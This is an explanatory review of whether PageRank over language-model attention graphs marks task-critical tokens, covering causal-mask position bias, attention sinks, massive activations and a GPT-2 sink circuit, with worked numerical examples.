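# Do high-PageRank attention hubs in large language models mark the input tokens that matter for a task?

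## The claim and the terms it depends on

A large language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes information between them through attention, which sets how much weight each token gives to each of the others. In a long input, a few tokens receive far more weight than the rest. Some researchers take these to be the tokens that the model's answer depends on.

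PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original ranking of web pages, can be used to rank input tokens by the attention they receive. A token ranks higher when other tokens give it more attention weight, and weight from a highly ranked token counts for more than weight from a low-ranked one. The top-ranked tokens are the input's attention hubs. The claim is that these hubs reliably mark the tokens that matter for the task. The rival view is that the ranking mostly reflects position and formatting.

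Using attention to find the tokens that matter is appealing partly because it takes less computation. The direct way to learn which tokens an answer depends on is to remove each one in turn and run the model again, which takes 10,000 runs for a 10,000-token prompt. The attention weights come from a single run, and using them to rank tokens requires no training or labelled examples.

### Attention in a model that generates text

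Take the sentence "Anna keeps her passport upstairs", and suppose that each word is one token. For each token the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers. It multiplies that vector by three matrices learned in training and so gets three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. The better the query of one token matches the key of another, the more of the other token's value flows into the first token's new vector. Write qᵢ for the query of token i, kⱼ and vⱼ for the key and value of token j, and d for the length of a key vector. Then

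Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from query i to key j, and oᵢ is what token i takes in. The exponentials and the division together form the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and each query's weights sum to 1. In an invented example, the weights from "upstairs" are 0.50 to "Anna", 0.10 to "keeps", 0.05 to "her", 0.25 to "passport" and 0.10 to itself.

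Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. "Anna" can therefore attend only to itself, while "upstairs" can spread its attention over all five tokens. The mask also lets "Anna" receive attention from all five tokens but "upstairs" only from itself, which gives earlier tokens an advantage unrelated to their meaning. Image models and older language models such as BERT, which reads a whole text at once, generally have no such mask.

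One set of query, key and value matrices makes up an attention head. A layer runs several heads side by side, adds their output to the old vectors, and passes the result through a small network and then to the next layer. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single input yields 144 tables of attention weights, and a token that dominates one table may get little attention in another. By the upper layers, the vector at "upstairs" already contains information from the other four words, so attention to that position is no longer attention to that word alone.

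An attention sink is a token, often the first, that draws heavy attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Su, Zhang and colleagues, in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), treat the essential property of a sink as the mismatch between the large amount of attention it receives and its small contribution to meaning or the task.

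### PageRank on an attention graph

An attention graph has one node for each token and an edge from each query to each key that it attends to, with the attention weight as the strength of the edge. Since the weights that leave a node sum to 1, they can serve as probabilities for a random walk: from "upstairs" the walk would go to "Anna" half the time and to "passport" a quarter of the time. PageRank is the long-run share of visits that each node gets from such a walk, if the walk also jumps now and then to a random node. The scores solve the equation

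π = (1 − a)u + aπP

in which π is the row of scores, one per token, summing to 1. P is the table of attention weights, with Pᵢⱼ the weight from query i to key j. The damping factor a, usually 0.85, is the probability that the walk follows an edge, and u lists the probabilities of where a jump lands, which for n tokens is 1/n each. For a single token j this comes to

πⱼ = (1 − a)/n + a Σᵢ πᵢPᵢⱼ

so each incoming weight counts in proportion to the score of the token it comes from. To solve it, a program starts with equal scores and applies the right-hand side again and again until the scores settle. The jumps guarantee that there is exactly one solution to settle on.

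A five-node graph shows the effect of weighting votes. Suppose two nodes each receive one full vote (a weight of 1) and nothing else. One vote comes from a node with a score of 0.30, the other from a node that receives no votes and has only its share of the jumps, 0.15/5 = 0.03. The first recipient scores 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.285 and the second 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.0555. A simple sum of incoming attention would give them equal scores. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) gives a five-token example in which the order changes. Token 0 receives the most direct attention, but it sends most of its own to token 3, which sends most of its own to token 4, and token 4 ranks highest in the long run.

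Personalised PageRank keeps the equation but changes u so that the jumps land on chosen tokens. If they landed only on the words of a question, for instance, the scores would show which tokens the question reaches, directly or through other tokens. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, make jumps to recent tokens more likely. They use the scores to decide which entries a model can drop from its KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse as the model generates text.

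Attention differs from voting in two ways. First, the softmax makes each query's weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, whereas a web page can have no outgoing links. Second, the model doesn't carry out PageRank's walk, which uses the same table of weights at every step. A head applies its table once, and the next layer uses new tables. Erel and colleagues acknowledge that attention implements only direct influence within a head, but they justify counting indirect paths on the grounds that the result is useful. Whether a high score has any bearing on the model's output is therefore an empirical question.

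Erel and colleagues use "hub" in a different sense from the claim. They call tokens that attention flows into "authoritative" and tokens that it flows out of "hubs", and they find the hubs by reversing the edges and ranking again. The attention hubs in the claim are their authoritative tokens.

### From web pages to tokens

Brin and Page (1998), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, modeled PageRank on academic citation. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. A "random surfer" who clicks on links and sometimes jumps to a random page will visit each page with a frequency roughly proportional to its score. The paper's prose defines the damping factor as the probability that the surfer jumps, but its formula makes it the probability that the surfer clicks a link, and the formula is the one to use. They reported that the scores agree well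 with people's sense of which pages are important, which is plausible for the web because someone chose to make each link.

In 2004, Mihalcea and Tarau's *TextRank* applied PageRank to words instead of web pages, without a neural network. It made each candidate word in a text a node, joined words that occur close together, and built keywords from the top-ranked third. Mihalcea and Tarau tested it on 500 abstracts of technical papers for which professional indexers had chosen keywords. TextRank did best when the graph admitted only nouns and adjectives. In that setting it proposed 6,784 keywords, 2,116 of which matched the indexers' choices, for a precision of 31.2% and a recall of 43.1%. This slightly beat the best trained system of the time on the combined measure of precision and recall. Results were significantly worse when the graph included all words except a list of common ones. So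 in its first use on text, PageRank worked best after a filter had removed most of the words that serve a grammatical role, and an attention graph normally has no such filter.

Once attention-based models became common, researchers could take the graph's edges from the model itself. *Match-Ignition* (Pang, Lan and Cheng, 2021) uses BERT to judge whether two long documents match, for example whether two news stories report the same event. At every layer it averages the attention of all heads, runs PageRank with a damping factor of 0.85 and discards the lowest-ranked tenth of the words, so that 400 words shrink to about 125 by the twelfth layer. On one set of Chinese news stories the system reached 86.3% accuracy, against 81.3% for BERT without the filters. Some of that gain may come from a separate filter that removes whole sentences by word overlap before BERT processes them. Discarding BERT's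 special markers, which open the input and separate its parts, made training unstable, so Pang and colleagues had to exempt them. The ranking evidently did not always protect tokens the model needed.

Earlier work had found plain attention weights an unreliable guide to which words are important, which was the reason for using PageRank instead. PageRank, though, is computed only from those weights. Following them over several steps may average out noise, but it may equally amplify a bias that all the tokens share.

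*Zero-TPrune* (Wang, Dedhia and Jha, 2023) states most plainly the assumption that important tokens are the ones to which other important tokens attend. It ranks the tokens of an image, which are small square patches, on that basis. Discarding low-ranked and near-duplicate patches cut the computation of a small image classifier by 34.7% and lowered its accuracy by 0.4%. This is good evidence that a classifier can do without many patches, but weaker evidence that the top-ranked ones are critical, since images are full of repetition and some patches were removed for similarity rather than low rank. Wang and colleagues also report that in some heads patches at the edge of the picture got very high scores, and that the background sometimes outranked the main object. They added a filter that ignores heads whose scores are spread too unevenly or too evenly.

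A later paper on image generation, *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026), likewise takes a larger score to mean greater influence along chains of attention. It adds that attention weights alone do not fully reflect the information a token carries, so it also computes a measure that multiplies the attention a token receives by the squared length of its value vector. A token with a tiny value vector passes on very little, however much attention it gets.

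*Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early example for large language models. Hu and colleagues wanted Llama-2-7B to give fewer fluent but false answers, partly by training it to recall a supporting fact for each question. In this recall training, they gave a weight of 1.1 instead of 1 to tokens of the fact that were names of people, places and the like, or that were among the 30 tokens with the highest PageRank on the model's attention. To check this choice, they measured how uncertain the model was over the words of the fact for 300 questions, and correlated that uncertainty with whether the model preferred a false answer. The correlation was 0.2088 with all words weighted equally, 0.2109 with extra weight on names, and 0.2129 with the PageRank tokens added. The gain of 0.002 from PageRank is negligible, and Hu and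 colleagues had used the ranking in training on little more than its intuitive appeal.

### What it means for a token to matter

These projects do not all use "important" in the same sense. For Mihalcea and Tarau, a word is important if a human indexer would choose it. In tests on language models, people usually judge which words are evidence for the answer. Given the question "Where is Anna's passport?", a reader would mark "upstairs" and perhaps "passport".

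An input token matters in a causal sense if changing or removing it alters the answer to the task, and such a token is called task-critical. For example, changing "upstairs" to "downstairs" changes the correct answer, while changing "keeps" to "stores" does not. The restriction to the task is necessary because losing some tokens, especially the first ones, can severely damage a model's fluency on any text. Causal tests and human marking often give the same result, but they can differ. If a document gives the passport's location twice, a reader will mark both passages, yet deleting either one alone may not change the answer.

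Kim and Park start from a third sense, in which a token matters if the model attends to it later. In one analysis, they score the tokens at one point in a text and check how well the scores predict which tokens draw attention further on. This is worth knowing for managing a cache, but as support for the claim about hubs it is close to circular, because it predicts attention from attention. A sink that draws heavy attention throughout a text would score very well on this test. Kim and Park also measure how far the model's output shifts when they remove low-scoring tokens. This is closer to the causal sense, though the output can shift without changing the answer to a task.

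The claim also has weaker and stronger versions. Suppose 10 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt are task-critical, and the hubs are the 20 tokens with the highest PageRank. Twenty tokens drawn at random would include 0.2 critical ones on average. If the hubs include two, that is ten times the rate expected by chance, and a paper could truthfully report a strong association. But 18 of the 20 hubs would be irrelevant to the answer, and 8 of the 10 critical tokens would not be hubs.

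"Hubs contain more critical tokens than chance" is a weak claim, because it can be true even when most hubs are not critical. "Most hubs are critical" is a claim about precision, and anyone who wants to read the hubs as an explanation of an answer needs it to be true. "Most critical tokens are hubs" is a claim about recall, and a system that discards everything except the hubs depends on it. Only the claims about precision and recall justify the word "reliably". Either can hold without the other. A very short list of hubs may contain only critical tokens and still miss most of what the answer needs, and a long enough list will include every critical token along with many that are not critical. Even TextRank, a success in its field, met neither standard. Judged by the indexers' choices, more than two thirds of its keywords were wrong, and it missed more than half of theirs.

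## What PageRank returns on causal attention before content counts

In a model that generates text, the causal mask strongly shapes the PageRank ranking even before the meanings of the words have any effect. A short proof shows this for a walk that never jumps. With jumps, the text length and damping factor determine the size of the effect.

### The first token absorbs the walk

Set the damping factor to 1, so that the walk only follows edges. The PageRank equation becomes π = πP, and Pᵢⱼ is zero whenever token j comes after token i. Start with the last token, n. Only token n itself can attend to it, so

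πₙ = πₙPₙₙ

The softmax gives every earlier token some weight, so Pₙₙ is below 1 and the equation holds only if πₙ is zero. Token n−1 receives attention only from itself and token n. Token n adds nothing because its score is zero, so token n−1 must also score zero. The same argument applies to every token down to the second. The first token can attend only to itself, so P₁₁ = 1 and its equation is π₁ = π₁, which any value satisfies. Since the scores must sum to 1, the first token has a score of 1.

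Every token after the first gives some attention to earlier tokens and none to later ones, so the walk moves towards the start of the text. It cannot leave the first token once it arrives, which makes that token an absorbing state. If every token gives the first one at least 5% of its attention, the chance that the walk is still elsewhere after 90 steps is below 1%. The proof does not depend on what the tokens are, so it holds equally for a contract, a poem and a list of random words.

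An appendix to *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) applies the same reasoning to attention that passes through a stack of layers. *ASAP* (2026) treats attention sinks as relaxed absorbing states, which accumulate more of the random walk's probability with each layer. Its sufficient condition for this accumulation is that every other token gives the sink more than an even share of its attention, though it notes that early layers may not meet this condition. Under a causal mask, the first token accumulates probability even when the condition is not met.

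The first token's score can't mean that it has gathered information from the text, because attention never updates it with anything from the other tokens (Lee, 2025, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*). If a model starts every input with the same marker, the vector at that position is the same for every prompt.

Random jumps let tokens other than the first keep some score. With a damping factor of 0.85, the walk follows about 5.7 edges on average between jumps, so it often restarts before it reaches the first token.

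### Reversing the edges

Some researchers draw the edges from key to query, the direction in which information flows. They divide each attention weight a token receives by the total it receives, so that the outgoing weights again sum to 1 and define a walk on the graph. The proof then applies in reverse. Without jumps, the last token gets the whole score, because it sends information only to itself while every other token sends some forwards. With jumps, a damping factor of 0.85 and even attention, five tokens score, from first to last, 0.048, 0.058, 0.076, 0.123 and 0.695.

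*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) presents a method for explaining the output of text classifiers such as BERT, which have no causal mask. The paper says the method does not suit GPT-style models, because a causal mask would let information flow only from early to late tokens, and the late tokens would accumulate disproportionate importance. This argument fits a graph with one-way edges, but the published algorithm also adds reverse edges between neighboring layers, so a walk would not get trapped at the end of the text. Position would still have an effect, because more queries can attend to an early token than to a late one.

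The same attention weights can therefore rank either the first or the last tokens of a text highest, depending on the direction of the edges. A finding about hubs is hard to interpret unless the researchers state that direction.

### A position baseline and a five-token example

Suppose that every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, so that Pᵢⱼ = 1/i. Token j then receives everything that token j+1 receives, plus a share of its own score through its attention to itself. This gives a rule for working out the scores from the last token to the first:

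πₙ = ((1 − a)/n) / (1 − a/n)

πⱼ = πⱼ₊₁ / (1 − a/j)

The position baseline is the PageRank that a token gets from its position alone. At a = 0.85, the first token's score equals the second token's score divided by 0.15, so it is about 6.7 times as high in a text of any length.

The figures below are an original calculation with a damping factor of 0.85. The first row is the baseline for five tokens. In the second row, tokens 4 and 5 each give 60% of their attention to token 3, as they might if it held the answer to a question. Token 4's weights are 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, and token 5's are 0.2, 0.05, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.1. Tokens 1 to 3 keep their even attention.

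| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention (position baseline) | 0.743 | 0.111 | 0.064 | 0.046 | 0.036 |
| Tokens 4 and 5 favor token 3 | 0.739 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Second row divided by the baseline | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| As second row, with jumps only to token 5 | 0.633 | 0.073 | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0.164 |

Token 3 receives most of the attention from both tokens that follow it, but it still ranks third in the raw ranking, as it did when attention was even. After scores are divided by the baseline, it ranks first, with a score about 1.40 times what its position alone would give it.

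The correction introduces a bias against the first token. A score cannot exceed 1, so the first token's ratio cannot exceed 1/0.743, or 1.35, even if the whole task depends on that token. A high ratio also shows only that a token gets more attention than its position explains. The token's content may be the reason, but the token could also be a punctuation mark or line break that the model has learned to attend to heavily.

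The last row uses personalised PageRank, with all jumps going to token 5. In a model that generates text, the vector at this last position determines the next token, so it makes sense to ask which tokens that position reaches. Token 3 now scores higher than token 2 without any correction. However, the first token still scores 0.633, and nearly all of token 5's score is the 0.15 it gets directly from the jumps. The baseline changes too. With even attention and the same jumps, token 3 would score 0.054, so its 0.122 is 2.24 times its baseline.

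The first token's share shrinks slowly as the text gets longer. In a 1,000-token text with even attention, it still gets about 33% of all PageRank, roughly 2,200 times as much as the last token. A researcher who picked the 20 top-ranked tokens as hubs would get the first 20 tokens of the text, in order.

### When the question follows the passage

In many prompts, a question follows the passage it is about. Under a causal mask, the passage tokens cannot attend to the question, so in every layer their queries, keys and values, and the attention weights among them, do not depend on it. Changing the question from "Where is Anna's passport?" to "Who is Anna's employer?" leaves the part of the attention graph within the passage unchanged.

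Uniform jumps make this worse. With 1,000 passage tokens and 20 question tokens, 20/1,020 of the jumps, about 2%, land where the task is known. A walk that starts in the passage can never enter the question, since all edges run backwards. PageRank is linear in the jump probabilities, so the scores split exactly into two parts:

π = 0.98 π(jumps to the passage) + 0.02 π(jumps to the question)

Only the second part can depend on the question, so replacing the question with another of the same length can shift at most about 2% of the total score between tokens.

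Scores in a long prompt are small, so 2% can still matter to one token. Suppose that token 500 holds the answer, that each of the 20 question tokens gives it 10% of its attention, and that attention is otherwise even. Token 500's score nearly doubles, from 0.00027 to 0.00052, but it still ranks only about 230th, behind tokens that score higher just because they come earlier. If each score is divided by its position baseline, token 500 ranks first. If jumps went only to the question tokens, it would rank sixth without any correction, behind the first five tokens of the passage.

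Experiments on prompt order confirm that accuracy suffers when earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 text-generating models multiple-choice reading tests in two layouts. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first, followed by the question and the answer options. It was 54.5% when the question and options came first and the passage last, almost the same as with no passage at all. In the second layout, the options cannot attend to the passage because it comes after them. When Ok and Lee kept the first layout but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy fell to 42.5%.

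They also report that order made almost no difference to models without a causal mask, such as BERT. This comparison is weak because those models scored about 22% on questions with four options, which is no better than guessing. The Flan-T5 models, which read the prompt without a causal mask and then generate an answer, scored well above chance and showed a gap of only 2.3 points.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven commercial models each prompt twice, so that tokens in the second copy could attend to everything in the first. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly lowered it. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length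 with periods didn't help.

Neither paper tests PageRank, but both are relevant to how to test it. If the question comes first, or the prompt appears twice, attention within at least one copy of the passage can depend on the task. In the layout that worked best for Ok and Lee, the passage comes first, so attention within it cannot depend on the task.

### Choices that change the ranking

Researchers who compute PageRank on attention have to decide how to handle self-attention, damping, heads and layers. In the five-token example, two of these choices are enough to change the token ranking. The next table is another original calculation, and all its rows use the attention weights in which tokens 4 and 5 favor token 3.

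| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping 0.85 | 0.739 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Damping 0.50 | 0.402 | 0.188 | 0.197 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| Damping 0.85, extra self-attention | 0.602 | 0.146 | 0.137 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Damping 0.85, no self-attention | 0.393 | 0.200 | 0.209 | 0.101 | 0.097 |

A lower damping factor shortens the walks, so they drift less toward the start of the text. At 0.50, token 3 moves up to second place. A higher damping factor brings back the absorbing state, and at 0.99 with even attention, the first token scores 0.98. The usual value of 0.85 comes from web search, and nothing about attention makes it a better choice than other values.

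Some methods account for residual connections, the steps at which a layer adds its output to the old vectors, by averaging the attention table with one in which every token attends only to itself. Erel and colleagues show that if the walk makes no jumps, this averaging only slows it down and leaves the long-run scores unchanged. With jumps, the scores do change. Half the steps now stay on the same token, which has the same effect as lowering the damping factor from a to a/(2 − a), here from 0.85 to 0.74.

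Removing the diagonal has a larger effect. The first token then has no outgoing edge, so the walk jumps from it to a random node, the standard remedy for a web page without links. The first token no longer traps the walk, and its score nearly halves. Token 3 again moves up to second place.

Most methods average the heads of a layer before ranking. Suppose one of a layer's 12 heads shows the strong preference for token 3 and the other 11 spread their attention evenly. After averaging, token 3 scores only 4% above its position baseline, compared with 40% in the single head. Erel and colleagues warn that averaging makes sense only if the heads are fairly similar. For image models, they instead give more weight to heads with a large second eigenvalue, which measures how slowly the walk settles. They take slow settling as a sign of clusters of related tokens. This would not carry over to a causal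 model, because its attention table is triangular and the eigenvalues of a triangular table are its diagonal entries. The second eigenvalue would therefore be just the largest weight that any token after the first gives to itself.

The choice between one layer and many matters because PageRank applies the same attention table repeatedly. With even attention and five tokens, the last token takes 20% of its input from the first token in one layer, as it does from every other token. If the model applied the table twice, the first token's share would be 46%, and with three applications it would be 67%. PageRank combines walks of all lengths, so running it on a single layer adds a preference for early tokens that the last token's own attention does not have.

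### Position bias in a stack of layers

A real model applies attention many times, so it may have a position bias of its own. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the attention tables of successive layers to find how much of each input token reaches each position. They prove that under a causal mask, the first token's share tends to 1 as the number of layers grows, while every later token's share shrinks at least exponentially. The proof assumes that the model's weights stay within fixed bounds, and it considers only attention. As in the absorbing-state argument, the result depends on the softmax never reducing a weight to zero.

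Wu and colleagues extend the result to two other masks. In the first, each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. The first token still eventually dominates, because its information can reach later tokens in several hops, but convergence is slower. In the second, all tokens can attend to the first K tokens, which can also attend to one another. The total share of these K tokens tends to 1, and each keeps some of it.

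Position encodings pull the other way. These are the parts of a model that tell it where tokens are, and many of them make attention favor nearby tokens. One kind, used in the ALiBi method, subtracts a penalty from the match between query and key that grows with their distance. Within one layer, the attention weight then falls off roughly as e^(−mx), where x is the distance and m the strength of the penalty. Over t layers the number of possible routes back to a token grows with its distance, which partly cancels the penalty. Wu and colleagues find that the most influential token lies at a distance of about

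x = t / (eᵐ − 1)

With m = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 190 after 20. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards recent tokens, and more layers move it towards the start. In the same analysis, rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, produces a similar trade-off with a much gentler decay.

The experiment used small attention-only networks that had to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. In training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. In testing, two places in the list held the same item, and only the position of the correct one varied. Under every position encoding tried, deeper networks favored earlier positions more. The distance penalty and RoPE both reduced this preference.

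No encoding of this kind fixes PageRank without jumps, because the walk still ends at the first token, however small the weights on earlier tokens are. But these encodings make the even-attention baseline inaccurate for real models, because the baseline gives recent tokens too little weight.

The theory of Wu and colleagues also predicts more concentration on the first token than real models show, as they acknowledge. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace this gap to residual connections. In their theory, each layer keeps a share 1 − λ of the old information and takes a share λ from attention. The first token still ends up with all the influence if the sum of λ over all layers grows without limit as layers are added, but later tokens keep some if the sum stays finite.

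They compared these predictions with measurements on ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured influence by calculating how strongly small changes to each input token's vector would alter the probability of the predicted next token. On a scale where 0 means identical profiles and 1 means that all influence is placed at the wrong end of the text, predictions from attention alone differed from the measured profile by 0.62 on average. A fixed half-and-half mix reduced the error only to 0.60, while estimating λ separately for each layer reduced it to 0.09. Measured influence was typically U-shaped, high at both ends of the text and low in the middle. The first token's dominance in the attention graph therefore greatly overstates its effect on the output.

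Part of this profile exists before a model has learned anything. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, notes that in a model with random weights, attention is close to even, as in the position baseline. For a token at a fraction x of the way through a long text, attention through H layers without residual connections gives an influence on the last position proportional to

(ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

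The predicted profile is flat for one layer and rises steeply towards the start for two or more. Residual connections add a spike at the last token, which makes the profile U-shaped. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, the predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99, and switching RoPE off made almost no difference. After training, the profile kept its U-shape and gained sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without any separator, the peaks appeared at the joins.

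A better position baseline for a trained model would include its positional encoding. Herasimchyk and colleagues provide a way to build one for ALiBi models. They set the content part of every query-key match to zero, which leaves only the causal mask and the distance penalty. Running PageRank on the resulting attention tables would show what position contributes in that particular model. This method doesn't work for RoPE, which acts on the queries and keys, so zeroing them also removes its effect. For RoPE models, they instead average attention over many texts, but that average also includes any position-specific patterns the model has learned.

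## Which tokens draw the most attention in trained models

In most trained language models, the first token draws far more attention than any other, and more than the causal mask alone would give it. The tokens that draw the next most attention are mostly periods, line breaks and common words such as "the". In at least one task, though, words that the answer depends on also draw heavy attention.

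### StreamingLLM and the line-break test

Xiao and colleagues found attention sinks while trying to run models on texts longer than their memory could hold. The obvious method, keeping only the most recent tokens in the KV cache, works until the first tokens of the text drop out, and then the model's predictions collapse. With only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book in its cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158, meaning it was about as unsure of each next token as if it had to pick among 5,158 equally likely ones. When the cache held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Their system, StreamingLLM, therefore keeps the first few tokens along with the most recent ones.

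To test whether the meaning of the opening tokens mattered, they replaced the first four with line breaks. The model still attended to them heavily, and perplexity was 5.60. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from having some token in those positions.

Some models attend heavily to line breaks wherever they occur, so line breaks are not always a neutral substitute. This is less of a concern for Llama-2-13B, because Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the extreme internal values that go with heavy attention occur only at the first token in that model. A more important limit is that the test measured general prediction, not answers to a task.

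### How much attention the first token receives

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts the heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. In texts of 64 tokens, 92% of the heads in Llama-2-7B passed this threshold, as did 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would average about 7%, so training adds much to the advantage it gets from the mask.

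The sinks largely remained when Gu and colleagues fed the models random tokens, with the three figures becoming 90%, 75% and 91%. The figures fell to zero when the input was one token repeated 64 times, because every position then has the same internal vector and none stands out as a sink.

Larger models have stronger sinks, at least in the Llama 3.1 family. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter threshold of 80% of a head's attention. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 46% of heads passed, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. The type of text also has some effect. *The Singular Anchor* (Khalil, 2025) compared GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models on five kinds of text and found the first token dominant in all of them, most strongly in short texts and least in code.

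PageRank amplifies this dominance, as a short original calculation shows. Suppose that every later token gives the first one a share s of its attention. In a long text, the first token's score is then

π₁ ≈ as / (1 − a + as)

however the later tokens divide the rest. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured an average share of 46.7% across the layers of a 15-billion-parameter model. With s = 0.467 and a damping factor of 0.85, the first token gets 73% of all PageRank. The position baseline for a 1,000-token text is 33%.

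Some newer models don't have one stable sink. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, counted a layer as having a sink if at least half of its heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention. In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. With 256-token texts, 11 of 50 prompts had a sink at layer 15, none at the next full-attention layer, 11 at layer 47, and none at layer 51. GPT-OSS alternates full-attention layers with layers in which each token can attend to only a limited number of preceding tokens, so tokens beyond that limit can't attend to the first token in those layers. In models like these, whether the first token ranks highest can depend on the layer.

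### Why sinks form

The most direct explanation is that the softmax leaves a head with surplus attention when nothing in the text is relevant. Xiao and colleagues proposed that this surplus goes to the first tokens because nearly every later token can attend to them, so training can easily turn them into sinks.

Gu and colleagues tested this by training small models with a sigmoid function, which scores each query-key pair separately and does not force the weights to sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%, with no loss of predictive accuracy. When they kept the sigmoid but made the weights sum to 1 again, 30% of heads had a sink. In models with 1 billion parameters, dropping both the softmax and the normalization cut the share from 45% to 2.5% and made predictions very slightly worse. These results are strong evidence that forcing the weights to sum to 1 is at least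 part of the cause of sinks.

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave each head one extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the head's output. The extra key still became a sink in 73% of heads, the first token was no longer a sink in any head, and the model predicted text as well as before. Gu and colleagues conclude that a sink's key acts as a bias, a constant that absorbs unneeded attention. The sink's location depends on training, since the main sink moved to the second token when they put random tokens in the first two positions of every training text.

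Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks help a model keep its tokens' vectors distinct. Each layer blends the vectors of different tokens, and in a deep model with a long input the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. Attention to a sink passes on very little, so it slows the blending. To test this, they changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further into the other tokens' vectors when they removed the marker at the start of the input. In small models they trained themselves, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became more common as the texts got longer.

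The removal test is weaker evidence than the training experiment, which doesn't put the model outside its training conditions. Removing the opening marker from a model that has always seen one does, and this could disturb the model in other ways.

Some heads also use the sink to leave the current token nearly unchanged. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the marker has the smallest, so the head changes the current token substantially when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to the marker. High attention to the marker therefore indicates that this head's trigger, an apostrophe as the previous token, is absent.

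### Massive activations

Sinks usually occur with massive activations, a few numbers in a token's vector that are far larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues found at most four among about 40,000 numbers for a short text. The largest was around 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations appear in the same two dimensions of the vector for every input, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. In the layers after they appear, most attention goes to those two tokens. In other models, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, massive activations also occur at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and", "from" and "of".

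Sun and colleagues then changed these numbers as the model ran. Setting them to zero in Llama-2-7B cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average over other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. Accuracy evidently depends on the numbers being there, but not on their reflecting the current prompt. A researcher who deleted them would see a large drop in accuracy and could easily mistake it for evidence that they carry information about the task.

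*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* and a paper whose title refers to a gating channel both trace massive activations to a small part of the model.

According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that one number in the input to a layer's feed-forward network controls whether a token develops them. But attention sinks can exist without massive activations. In one variant that Qiu and colleagues trained, the largest activations shrank from about 1,050 to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention.

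### A circuit in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how the sink arises in one small model. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector at the first position into one with massive activations. Every query in GPT-2 includes a learned constant, the query bias, and the key matrix turns the massive activations into a key that matches this constant. The first position therefore gets a high attention score whatever the query's content.

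They tested each part on 300 short samples of ordinary language, mathematics and code. The table gives the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Erase the first token's identity but keep its position vector | 56.1% |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 1.7% |
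| Remove the query bias | 25.1% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 28.3% |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the massive activations | 36.7% |
| Zero three random columns | 56.3% |

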